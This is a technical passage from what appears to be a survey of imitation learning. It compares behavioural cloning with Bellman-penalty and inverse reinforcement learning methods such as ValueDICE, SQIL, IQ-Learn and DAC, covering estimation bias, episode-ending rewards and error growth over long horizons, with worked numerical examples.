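It helps to check the quality of the log before choosing a weight. *Expert or not?* (2025) points out that plain cloning can do badly when a log mixes expert and irrelevant behaviour, whereas offline reinforcement learning can combine useful parts of different trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends running plain cloning first. If an offline method can't beat it, either the log contains too little information to improve on cloning or the method is overfitting its value estimates.

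## What the objectives learn about transitions

Unlike cloning, an objective with a Bellman term uses the recorded next states, because the implied reward depends on their values. How much a learner can infer from them depends on which transitions its data includes.

### Four sources of transitions

| Source | What the learner can find out | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next states in the demonstrations | Where the demonstrator's own actions lead | Nothing about other actions |
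| Extra recorded transitions | Where other actions lead, as far as the log covers them | The log may miss the states the learner reaches |
| The learner's own rollouts | Where its own mistakes lead | It needs access to the environment |
| A learned model | A prediction for any action in any state | The predictions can be wrong far from the data |

RCAL uses the first two sources, while SQIL and GAIL rely on rollouts. The fourth requires a lot of data in large environments. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) points out that the data needed to estimate transition probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten variables with 20 values each already give about ten trillion states.

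A Bellman term uses the recorded next states directly, so it needs no model. But when transitions are random, squaring the error introduces the bias mentioned in the introduction.

### The variance term

Let R be the implied reward of a state-action pair, and let R̂ = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) be its estimate from one sampled next state. The two differ only by the luck of the transition:

R̂ = R − γ( V(s′) − E[V(s′)] )

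Now square both sides and average over next states. The cross term disappears because the luck averages to zero, which leaves

E[ R̂² ] = R² + γ² Var[ V(s′) ]

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) credits the discovery of this problem to Baird in 1995.

The extra term doesn't contain Q(s,a), so for given next-state values the squared error is still minimised at the correct average, whereas RCAL's absolute error is minimised at the median. The bias pulls the values of the possible next states towards one another.

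Suppose the traffic light is equally likely to be green or red, only one action is available in each case, and the episode then ends with a reward of 2 at green or 0 at red. The correct values are 2 and 0. But minimising the sampled squared errors at γ = 0.99, counting each step as often as it occurs, gives values of about 1.5 and 0.5, even with unlimited data. A learner with these values would underestimate the benefit of a route with more green lights by about half. In RBC, the same squared-error term helps to set the constants that cloning does not determine.

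The term is zero if transitions are deterministic or if all possible next states have the same value. It also has no effect on training if the algorithm treats V(s′) as a constant in each update, as most deep Q-learning does, because the gradient is then linear in V(s′) and random variation in the next state averages out. But such an algorithm no longer minimises a single fixed loss, and Kang and colleagues cite a warning that methods of this type can diverge even with unlimited data.

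Double sampling removes the bias from the loss itself by drawing two independent next states for the same state and action, then multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. At the traffic light, with next values of 2 and 0 and a Q-value of 0.99, each estimate is −0.99 or 0.99. The product is 0.98 if the colours match and −0.98 if they don't, so it averages to zero, the correct value. This requires a simulator that can repeat the same situation. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) notes that logged data can't supply the second sample. Double sampling also makes training noisier, according to *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

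The alternative is an auxiliary function, which works with one sample. *SBEED* (2017) uses the identity

x² = max over ν of [ 2νx − ν² ]

With x = R, the right-hand side is linear in R, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of it for any fixed ν. An equivalent method is to train a second function h(s,a) to predict V(s′) and subtract its squared error:

R² = E[ R̂² ] − γ² min over h of E[ (V(s′) − h(s,a))² ]

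At the light, the best prediction is 1 and its squared error is 1, so the subtraction removes exactly the surplus. However, the learner must now train two functions against each other, which IQ-Learn was designed to avoid. Kang and colleagues prove that alternating gradient steps still converge to the correct Q-function under their assumptions. The correction can also fail in practice when states are continuous, because each state-action pair usually appears only once. If h is flexible enough to memorise every recorded V(s′), its error is zero and nothing is subtracted.

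### Whether offline methods are "dynamics-aware"

Garg and colleagues call IQ-Learn "dynamics-aware", in contrast to cloning, and they apply the label to the offline version too. The offline version's loss contains next states, but its only data are the demonstrations. We can test the label on the earlier two-state loop, where the demonstrator always stays in D and never visits X. If we swap the effects of the two actions in X, so that *stay* leads to D and *back* leads to X, the demonstrations don't change. A learner that has only the demonstrations must therefore treat the two environments alike, whatever its regulariser. If it chooses the action that returns it to D in one environment, the same action keeps it in X in the other.

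The recorded next states still link the values of the demonstrated states to one another. If the demonstrator took several actions in one state, they also link each action's Q-value to the value of the state it led to. These links can change how a neural network generalises. Garg and colleagues matched the demonstrator's performance on Acrobot offline, using a single trajectory, although RCAL's penalty had hurt performance on the same task. Such results suggest that a penalty can be a useful regulariser, but the network's behaviour in unseen states is still a guess.

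### ValueDICE

The best-studied case is ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, designed to match occupancies without fresh rollouts. They start from a standard formula for the KL divergence from the learner's occupancy ρ to the demonstrator's ρ_E:

−KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = min over x of: log E_demo[ e^x ] − E_π[ x ]

The best x is log(ρ/ρ_E) plus a constant. It acts as a cost, which is high where the learner goes more often than the demonstrator. The last term is an average over the learner's own behaviour and would normally need new rollouts after every update. To remove it, Kostrikov and colleagues write the cost as

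x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ ν(s′,a′) ]

where a′ is the learner's next action. The last term then telescopes, as in IQ-Learn, and leaves

max over π, min over ν: log E_demo[ e^(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)]) ] − (1 − γ) E[ ν(s₀,a₀) ]

The function ν is the total expected cost after an action. The objective needs only demonstrations and starting states, and in practice ValueDICE treats every recorded state as a starting state. When the learner can interact with the environment, the method mixes stored experience into both distributions with a weight of 10%, and the demonstrator's policy remains optimal.

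In a small test with states arranged in a ring, the demonstrations covered only three neighbouring states. ValueDICE learned to move towards two of them from every state on the ring, which behavioural cloning could not have done. But by the argument about the two-state loop, learning to do this requires transitions from the other states.

Random transitions cause a bias here too, because the average over next states is inside an exponential. If γ is 0.99 and ν is 2 after a green light and 0 after a red one, using a single sampled next state makes the exponential 53% too large on average. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) also notes that the objective is unbiased only for deterministic transitions. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge the bias but found that single samples worked well enough on simulated robots, whose transitions are almost deterministic.

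They also ran ValueDICE offline with one demonstration, and it beat cloning. This is surprising if demonstrations contain no information about unseen states.

### When ValueDICE reduces to cloning

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for that result. Suppose the learner gives some probability to an action that the demonstrator never took in a recorded state. The value of ν for that action enters the offline objective only through the learner's policy, so the inner minimisation can raise that value without limit and drive the objective to minus infinity. To avoid this, the learner must take only recorded actions in recorded states, which is what cloning does if the demonstrator is deterministic.

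Li and colleagues prove that the cloned policy is one of the optimal solutions when γ = 0 and the policy is tabular. They found the case γ > 0 technically difficult. The argument about ν still applies there, but a full proof must also show that copying the demonstrator keeps the objective finite, which can fail if a recording breaks off. They instead study a related objective, the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancies. They prove that the cloned policy is its only optimal solution for finite episodes and one demonstration, under mild conditions.

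Their experiments used simulated robots and one complete demonstration, without interaction. Three of the results suggest that transitions were not what gave ValueDICE its advantage:

- ValueDICE could still beat plain cloning with γ set to 0, which removes the next state from the objective.
- Without a penalty that keeps the network's weight matrices close to orthogonal, ValueDICE did badly.
- Plain cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. With a small squared penalty on the network's weights, it matched ValueDICE.

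Kostrikov and colleagues had already given their cloning baseline the same orthogonality penalty, so a lack of regularisation may not fully explain the original gap. Their cloned policy also learned the variance of its actions, while the one in *Rethinking ValueDice* was deterministic. Li and colleagues found that learning the variance with shared network layers made cloning much worse, so part of the original gap may come from that choice.

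Li and colleagues then let the learner interact with the environment. With one complete demonstration, interaction made little difference to ValueDICE. With ten demonstrations that kept only one step in 20, ValueDICE failed, but Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a variant of GAIL that reuses stored experience, succeeded. They attribute this failure to the lack of a target network, a slowly updated copy that stabilises Q-learning. That is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

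Li and colleagues say their results don't show that ValueDICE is weaker than cloning. They mostly criticise the benchmark. If transitions are deterministic and episodes start in similar states, a cloned policy can stay on the recorded path and never need to recover. The same concern applies to *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which changed the objective to remove ValueDICE's biases and recovered the demonstrator's policy offline from one demonstration. Showing that the new objective was responsible would require a comparison with a well-regularised clone. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues also object that ValueDICE relies on an assumption about its samples that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested this on one robot, HalfCheetah, with demonstrations from several sources, and found that ValueDICE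 could fail depending on which demonstrations it received.

### Rewards at the end of an episode

When a transition ends the episode, the learner still needs a value for what comes afterwards. Most implementations use zero, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that zero is not a neutral choice.

GAIL's usual reward, log(1 + ρ_E/ρ), is never negative, so each extra step can only add to the total. In one example with two states and a goal, the demonstrator goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. If the learner goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing, the discriminator gives a reward of log 2 for the first move, log 3 for reaching the goal and nothing for turning back. At γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, because the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.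 Another common form of the reward is always negative, so the learner can do better by ending the episode early.

This bias can look like successful imitation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the researchers replaced the discriminator with one that gave every action the same positive reward. Without using any demonstrations, the learner reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat cloning. On a robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

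DAC adds an explicit absorbing state after each episode ends and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it. With this change, the robot arm learned the task quickly.

Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that IQ-Learn has the same problem because it gives absorbing states a value of zero. With that zero value, LS-IQ's fixed rewards of 1 for the demonstrator and −1 for the learner, and γ = 0.99, a learner that wanders away from the demonstrations forever has a value of −100, while one that falls over immediately gets −1, so falling is by far the better choice. LS-IQ instead continues the fixed reward forever after the episode ends, so an absorbing state is worth 100 on the demonstrator's transitions and −100 on the learner's.

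Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a task where a point must reach a central goal without touching an area that ends the episode. The point reached the goal consistently with the new rule but not with IQ-Learn's. One version of IQ-Learn also did badly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where falls are more likely to end an episode than on Ant or HalfCheetah. The researchers suspect the same bias is the cause, although these robots differ in other ways too.

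### A demonstrated action that ends the episode

Entropy bonuses also introduce a bias. Suppose that in state D the demonstrated action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the only other action leads to state X with no reward. In X, the learner can return to D or stay, and neither action gives a reward. The value after the episode ends is zero, as in SQIL.

At γ = 0.9 and temperature 1, the soft values are 4.55 for D and 5.03 for X. The demonstrated action has a Q-value of 1, while drifting has a Q-value of 0.9 × 5.03 = 4.52. The learner therefore takes the demonstrated action only about 3% of the time. That action ends the episode, so the learner would lose the entropy bonuses from all later steps.

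In the earlier two-state loop, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. Here the same rule makes the learner drift to X and stay there. To make the learner take the demonstrated action 90% of the time, we would have to raise its reward to about 13.6 or, equivalently, lower the temperature to about 0.07. If we instead keep giving the reward of 1 after the episode ends, as LS-IQ does for demonstrations, the absorbing state has a value of 10 and the probability of the demonstrated action rises to 78%.

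Reddy and colleagues nevertheless report that SQIL is not sensitive to the reward at endings. They kept this reward at zero throughout, and SQIL did well both on tasks where ending is bad, such as walking without falling, and on those where success requires it, such as landing. Varying the reward within one task would be stronger evidence. In Lunar Lander, which has four actions, endless random behaviour would be worth up to 139 in an exact solution at γ = 0.99, far more than the reward of 1 for the final step.

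SQIL may have avoided the problem because it never came close to solving the soft Bellman equation exactly. Its loss gave the learner's own transitions a weight of only 10⁻⁶ in that game, so the Q-values of undemonstrated actions may not have included the value of continuing forever. If so, solving the equation more accurately could produce a worse policy.

### When the transitions change

Whether a learner can reuse an implied reward after the environment changes depends on the form of the reward. Garg and colleagues' single-transition form is r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), so Q(s,a) = r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) holds for each next state separately. The same Q-function therefore solves the soft Bellman equation whatever the transition probabilities are, and an agent retrained on these rewards in a changed environment ends up with its old policy.

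If we average over next states to get r(s,a), the old transition probabilities become part of the reward. The retrained policy can then change, but how it changes depends on the arbitrary constants c(s), as in the earlier example of a new road layout. With the single-transition form, the agent in that example takes the side road 50% of the time, whatever the constant is.

To predict what the driver would do, we need an assumption that fixes the constants. Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) can restrict the reward to depend only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so any preference between them must come from the states they lead to. If the driver is nine times as likely to brake as to carry on, and each action always leads to the same next state, the state after braking must be worth (log 9)/0.99 = 2.22 more than the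 state after carrying on. Enough comparisons like this determine the constants up to one overall level, and the reward can transfer. But if the driver dislikes the act of braking itself, the method wrongly treats that dislike as a difference in the value of the states that follow.

Kang and colleagues note that AIRL's guarantee holds only when transitions are deterministic. AIRL uses the value of the recorded next state, while the demonstrator's choice depends on the average value over possible next states. When transitions are random, these two values differ by the residual from the equivalence theorem.

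Cao and colleagues' approach doesn't restrict the reward in this way, but it needs demonstrations from a second environment that differs enough from the first. Kang and colleagues follow the economists and assume that the reward of one anchor action is known in every state. They can then recover the other rewards and use them to predict, for example, how customers would respond to a coupon. Their method matched or beat existing ones on simulated decisions about when to replace bus engines, including a version with a very large state space. These tests don't show how often a suitable anchor exists in practice. If the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the method can still reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly, so the error appears only after the environment changes.

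## Errors over long horizons

Even in an unchanged environment, a learner's own mistakes can take it to states that the demonstrator never visited. How much reward the learner loses through these mistakes depends on the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. (H stood for entropy in earlier formulas.) In some analyses, the reward lost by cloning grows with the square of H, in others it hardly depends on H, and in others it grows exponentially.

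### One mistake and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the quadratic bound. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate of ε per step, measured in the states the demonstrator visits. Until its first mistake, the learner sees the same states as the demonstrator would. The probability of a mistake somewhere in the episode is therefore at most εH. In the worst case, the learner then pays 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most H of those, so the expected extra cost is at most

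εH × H = εH²

If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first one comes about halfway through on average, which halves the number of steps lost. With ε = 0.001, a learner that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step episode and 368 of a 1,000-step one.

Some problems reach the full bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives an example in which the learner's cost is (1 − εH)J + εH², where J is the demonstrator's cost. A learner has this cost if it makes mistakes only at the first step, with probability εH, and a mistake there leads to a cost of 1 at every step. For example, a driver might choose between a motorway and a dead end at the start of a 100-step journey. Choosing wrongly 10% of the time is an average error of only 0.1% per step, but the driver then spends an average of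 10 steps per journey on the wrong road.

Mistakes reduce expected return less when they are recoverable. Suppose one wrong action, followed by the demonstrator's policy, lowers expected return by at most u compared with following that policy throughout. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's expected return is then at most uεH below the demonstrator's. Their proof replaces the demonstrator with the learner one step at a time. Each of the H replacements lowers expected return by at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step. If the demonstrator could always get back on course within a few steps, u does not grow with the horizon, so the bound grows linearly with H.

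However, ε in this linear bound is the error rate in the states the learner visits, which the cloning loss does not measure. In the earlier two-state loop, the demonstrator could return from X to D in one step, but the demonstrations contain no examples of this. Over 100 steps, a cloned learner that has a 0.1% chance of leaving D at each step and then stays in X loses about 4.9 steps on average. If it has a 50% chance of returning at each step in X, it loses about 0.3.

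The DAgger algorithm, by Ross and colleagues, reduces the learner's error in the states it reaches itself. The learner acts, the demonstrator labels the states the learner reached with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. A Bellman penalty needs no extra labels, but it needs transitions that show which actions lead back to the demonstrated states.

### Counting the consequences in the error

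*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) compares cloning with GAIL in the discounted setting, where the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). The bound on lost reward is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)² for cloning and 1/(1 − γ) for GAIL.

The linear bound follows from the earlier result for bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, the total discounted rewards of two policies differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between their occupancies.

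However, the two bounds use different errors. The hard example for cloning has a starting state and two absorbing states. Suppose one absorbing state gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives none, and the learner chooses the wrong one 10% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the expected loss in discounted return is 9.9.

| Measure of error | Its value | Loss divided by the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of wrong actions in the demonstrator's states | 0.001 | 9,900 |
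| Total variation distance between occupancies | 0.1 | 99 |

The occupancy distance is 100 times as large as the cloning error because it already includes the time spent in the wrong absorbing state. The smaller multiplier therefore does not make the learner better. Xu and colleagues say that their result does not show that GAIL is better overall. GAIL's advantage is that it can reduce the occupancy distance directly, using rollouts that show where its mistakes lead.

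Their cloning bound can also be improved. It is 2√2 R_max √ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the average KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the learner's. KL divergences add up along an episode, so the divergence between the two occupancies is at most ε/(1 − γ). Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, limits the loss to √2 R_max √ε/(1 − γ)^1.5. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the new bound is 14 and the original is 283, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 200. A quadratic dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is correct when the bound uses the rate of wrong actions, as the example shows, but not when it uses the square root of the KL divergence.

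The experiments used three simulated robots, three demonstrations and three seeds. Behavioural cloning fell behind GAIL as the discount factor γ increased, but was competitive again with many demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues also examined the restrictions on GAIL's rewards. A smaller set of rewards is easier to estimate from a few demonstrations, but it may not include the true reward. If the set contains only constant rewards, every learner scores the same as the demonstrator. A penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output worked best at intermediate strengths. At γ = 0.999, weights of 0.1 and 1 worked better than 0 or 10.

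### When cloning does not depend on the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged the view that cloning has to perform worse over long horizons by measuring error over whole episodes instead of single steps.

Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, and let p be the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator's choices at least once in an episode. If the total reward of an episode is between 0 and R, the learner's average reward is at most Rp below the demonstrator's, because the two get the same reward in every episode without a departure. This also holds when transitions are random.

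Now suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies Π that includes the demonstrator's. A policy that departs with probability p matches N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). Adding up this probability over all the policies shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches all the demonstrations has

p ≤ log( |Π|/δ ) / N

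With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, p is at most 1.7%. The horizon does not appear in the formula. A longer episode gives the learner more chances to make a mistake, but each demonstration also contains more decisions that can rule out a wrong policy.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If a policy typically makes just one wrong decision in an episode where it departs from the expert, its error per step is ε = p/H, so εH² = pH. The bound grows quadratically with H when ε is fixed, but here ε falls as the demonstrations get longer.

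For policies that give probabilities, the corresponding measure is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over episodes:

D²(P,Q) = Σ ( √P(τ) − √Q(τ) )², summing over episodes τ

With a deterministic demonstrator, this distance lies between p and 2p. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that Foster, Block and Misra showed that maximum likelihood cloning reduces it at a rate of 1/N if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and is not too large. Log-loss suits this purpose because its sum over an episode, L, is minus the log-probability that the learner repeats every recorded action in the recorded states. Therefore, p is the average of 1 − e^(−L) over the demonstrator's episodes, which is at most the average of L.

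The result depends on several conditions, including the scale of the reward. If an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the loss does not grow with the horizon H. If each step can earn 1, R is H and the loss grows linearly with H.

Another condition is that the policy class must not grow with the horizon. A network that uses the same weights at every step can meet this condition. But if the learner needs a separate table of actions for each step, log |Π| is proportional to H, and the quadratic dependence returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that with S states and no interaction, the best possible worst-case loss is of order SH²/N, and that cloning achieves this for deterministic demonstrators. Letting the learner query the demonstrator does not improve the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in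 Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) explains that in the hard instance, the learner has a probability of about S/N at each step of being in a state where it has never seen the correct action. The paper points to knowledge of the transition probabilities as a way to reduce the dependence on H.

Random demonstrators are harder to match. Suppose a driver brakes at a junction 90% of the time, and only braking earns a reward. The estimated probability of braking has a standard error of 0.03 after 100 observations and 0.003 after 10,000, so the error shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N. According to Zhou and colleagues, the general bound for random demonstrators has this slower rate in the worst case and improves when the variance is low. They also note that cloning with a table can have an expected loss of order 1/N even for random demonstrators. In the junction example, overestimates and underestimates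 of the braking probability cancel on average, although any one data set still has an error of order 1/√N.

### Continuous actions

A network that predicts steering angles will almost never output exactly the demonstrator's angle. It therefore departs from a deterministic demonstrator in every episode, so p is 1 and the bound Rp is uninformative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can estimate a function to within an average error of 1/n from n noiseless examples, yet its predictions are exactly right with probability zero.

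The effect of the learner's errors over a long horizon depends on whether small deviations grow. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. If the system is stable under the learner's control, the extra cost is at most a constant times the learner's total action error, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. But a learner without a model of how its actions affect the state can't check this condition.

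Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that exploit this gap. Each system's state has two coordinates. Both systems are stable without any control, and each is also stable when controlled by its own demonstrator. The demonstrations show only how to act when the first coordinate is zero, and the two systems and their demonstrators look identical on those demonstrations.

In both systems, the demonstrator's action cancels the influence of the second coordinate on the first. Suppose the learner copies this, and let a be its response to the first coordinate, which it has to guess. For one choice of the construction's parameter (μ = 0.2), each step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by

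1.2 + a in system 1, or a − 0.95 in system 2

The demonstrators use a = −1.2 and a = 0.95, which remove the error in one step. But the two factors that multiply the error at each step always differ by 2.15, so at least one has a size of 1.075 or more. At a size of 1.075, an error of 0.0001 in that system grows to about 0.14 after 100 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the demonstrator. In system 1, the demonstrator cancels the influence that keeps the uncontrolled system stable.

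The full construction adds a difficult prediction at the first step, so that the learner starts with some error in the first coordinate. If ε is the error a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's states, the worst-case extra cost is at least a constant times

min( 1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²) )

where L limits how steep the policy is and M limits how sharply it curves. The cost therefore grows exponentially with the horizon until it reaches a cap.

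The theorem covers smooth policies that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It applies to any method that trains them from demonstrations alone, including offline inverse reinforcement learning, and even to offline reinforcement learning that is given the reward. A Bellman penalty on the demonstrated transitions can't avoid the problem, just as it couldn't train the learner to return from X in the two-state loop.

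| | Ross and Bagnell | Foster, Block and Misra | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error on demonstrations | Rate of wrong actions per step | Hellinger distance between whole episodes | Distance between actions |
| What the learner can achieve | Not specified; ε is given | A near-exact match, from a limited policy class | A close match, but never an exact one |
| Consequence of a mistake | Up to 1 per remaining step | At most R in total | A deviation that can grow at every step |
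| Dependence on H | Quadratic for fixed ε | None beyond its effect on R and the policy class | Exponential, up to a cap |

More complicated policies can do better on this construction. In simulations of the hard system, ordinary cloning got worse at controlling the system as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better. Predicting and executing four or eight actions at a time, known as action chunking, helped further and stopped the exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the uncontrolled system, because the learner does not react to its own errors during a chunk. Random actions also beat every learned policy on long runs, because this system settles down when left alone and the test measured only the error in the first coordinate.

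Demonstrations that spread over a region around the usual path, for instance because of small random disturbances, let the learner see how the demonstrator corrects deviations. If the demonstrator also stabilises the system, the error of plain cloning grows at most polynomially with the horizon. But if the uncontrolled system is unstable, then for some problems no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth, whatever kind of policy it uses. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often real robots behave like the constructed systems.

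### How regularisation speeds up learning

The theory of regularised inverse reinforcement learning mostly concerns how quickly errors fall with more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of features, with an entropy bonus. They prove that with n demonstrations, the excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions over episodes falls as 1/n. The excess is measured relative to the best reward in the class, so the demonstrator need not be soft-optimal for any reward in that class. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning had a rate of 1/√n.

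The improvement comes from the curvature of the loss. Consider a one-step problem in which braking has an unknown reward θ and carrying on has a reward of 0. At temperature 1, the min-max loss is

log(1 + e^θ) − θ × (recorded share of braking)

The data affect only the second term, which is linear in θ, so the loss's curvature comes from the soft value. The soft value's second derivative is the probability of braking times the probability of carrying on, which is 0.09 for the driver who brakes 90% of the time. After 100 observations, the recorded share of braking is typically wrong by 0.03, which shifts the estimate of θ by about 0.03/0.09 = 0.33. The excess loss is about ½ × 0.03²/0.09 = 0.005, or 1/(2n). It is proportional to the square of the sampling error, so it falls as 1/n while the sampling error falls as 1/√n.

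Without the entropy bonus, the soft value would become the larger of θ and 0. The loss would then be smallest at θ = 0 for any recorded share strictly between 0 and 1, so we could not infer from the data how much the driver prefers braking.

With many features, the loss must curve in every direction, so every change in the feature weights must affect behaviour. The curvature must also change slowly enough for this local calculation to remain accurate, and the paper proves that it does. The guarantee holds only above a minimum number of demonstrations, which can grow with the square of the horizon when transitions are random. If transitions are deterministic, the horizon affects this minimum only through the size of the features' total over an episode.

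Cloning also achieves the 1/n rate for a suitable policy class with d features, so the rate alone does not favour inverse reinforcement learning. The earlier equivalence theorem shows that both methods minimise the same population loss when they describe the same policies. Inverse reinforcement learning does have an advantage if the task's true reward belongs to the chosen reward class. Matching the demonstrator's average features then directly limits the loss of reward, even if the learner's episodes differ from the demonstrator's in other ways.

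The earlier 1/K + 1/N bound by Zhou and colleagues, for K practice episodes and N demonstrations, applies to an adversarial method and holds even for random demonstrators. Their KL penalty adds curvature in the policy, and their squared penalty adds curvature in the reward.

For a state-action pair with occupancy gap x and a reward penalty of strength m, the reward r that maximises xr − ½mr² is x/m. If the estimate of x is wrong by Δ, the reward is wrong by Δ/m, but the objective is only Δ²/(2m) below its maximum. Without the penalty, and with rewards between −1 and 1, the best reward is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of x, and choosing the wrong sign can lower the objective by up to 2Δ. Sampling errors in x are typically of order 1/√N, so the penalty reduces the possible shortfall in the objective from order 1/√N to order 1/N.

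The KL penalty can also reduce the loss caused by small errors in the Q-function. Suppose two actions have equal true values and equal reference probabilities, but the learner overestimates one of them by 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1, it takes that action with probability 0.525, which lowers the regularised objective by only 0.00125. If the error falls by a factor of 10, this loss falls by a factor of 100. A greedy learner with an error of 0.1 can choose an action worth up to 0.1 less than the best one, so its worst-case loss falls only in proportion to the error.

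This fast rate applies to the regularised objective, not to the task reward, and more data would not remove the bias that the penalties introduce. Weakening the penalties reduces this bias but also lowers the curvature m. If the bias is proportional to m and the estimation error to 1/(mN), the best choice is m of order 1/√N, which makes both of order 1/√N, slower than the fast rate of 1/N.

### Smoothing without transitions

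Some penalties on cloning ignore transitions altogether. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, start from a penalty that asks for similar actions in similar states:

cloning loss + λ × average over s of Σᵢ wᵢ ‖f(s) − f(sᵢ)‖²

Here f(s) is the predicted action, the sᵢ are the demonstrated states nearest to s, and closer neighbours have larger weights wᵢ. The penalty reduces the erratic changes in predicted action between neighbouring states that plain cloning allows.

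Pfeifer and colleagues then build the smoothing into the policy instead of the loss. In a simple version, the policy predicts an action for each of the k nearest demonstrated states and averages the predictions. Their analysis breaks the policy into patterns of variation over the network of neighbouring states, each with a number μ between 0 and 2 that is larger for rougher patterns. An explicit penalty with weight λ multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + λμ), while averaging multiplies it by 1 − μ. They call the two equivalent at λ of about 1. This is accurate for smooth patterns, where the factors are 0.91 and 0.90 at μ = 0.1. But the factors are 0.5 and 0 at μ = 1, and 0.33 and −1 at μ = 2, so averaging can flip the sign of the roughest patterns without shrinking them.

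The final method, DARP, also gives the network each neighbour's recorded action and the difference between the neighbour's state and the current one. It beat standard cloning by 15–46% on simulated robots and manipulation tasks, including some with camera images, without extra data or interaction. These gains don't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the network also receives more informative inputs. The paper stresses how much the choice of inputs matters.

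The claim that smoothing makes errors accumulate more slowly than linearly needs more caution. The paper's bound multiplies the existing deviation by a constant at each step and adds the new action error. If that constant is 1.1, a deviation can grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, even if the policy makes no further errors. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies specifically to smooth policies, and its cap is higher for smoother ones. Smoothing can reduce the initial error, but it can't tell the learner whether an action will correct a deviation or make it larger. (DARP's own policies may fall outside that theorem, because the set of neighbours can change abruptly.)

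Smoothness can also favour the wrong action. If the demonstrated states nearest to an icy road are dry roads where the driver accelerated, a smoothness penalty encourages the learner to accelerate on ice. A Bellman penalty computed on a few transitions from icy roads can lead it to brake, as in the earlier RCAL example.

### When a Bellman-style penalty should help

For a deterministic demonstrator, the cloning loss on held-out demonstrations, summed over each episode and averaged across episodes, is an upper limit on p, the probability of any departure. If the loss is 0.0001 per step over 100 steps, the learner departs in at most 1% of episodes, so it loses at most 1% of R. Plain cloning is then good enough for matching the demonstrator, provided the starting states and transitions stay the same. If the loss is 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps, the total is 10, which is uninformative because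 p can't exceed 1. With a stochastic demonstrator, the loss includes the demonstrator's entropy, so a large total may not indicate a problem.

A Bellman-style penalty helps most when demonstrations are scarce, mistakes are recoverable and the learner has transitions from states outside the demonstrations. SQIL's advantage over cloning when starting positions are shifted is consistent with this. The penalty can also help in continuous control. In the two-system example, the learner could tell from a single observed transition with an error in the first coordinate which system it is in, and therefore how to correct the error.

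If mistakes are irreversible, the learner can't use information about how to recover from them. Transitions can still help identify which early decisions matter most, but the learner mainly needs more demonstrations of those decisions. If the only transitions come from the demonstrations, a well-regularised behavioural clone may do as well as a method that learns from transitions, as it did against ValueDICE.

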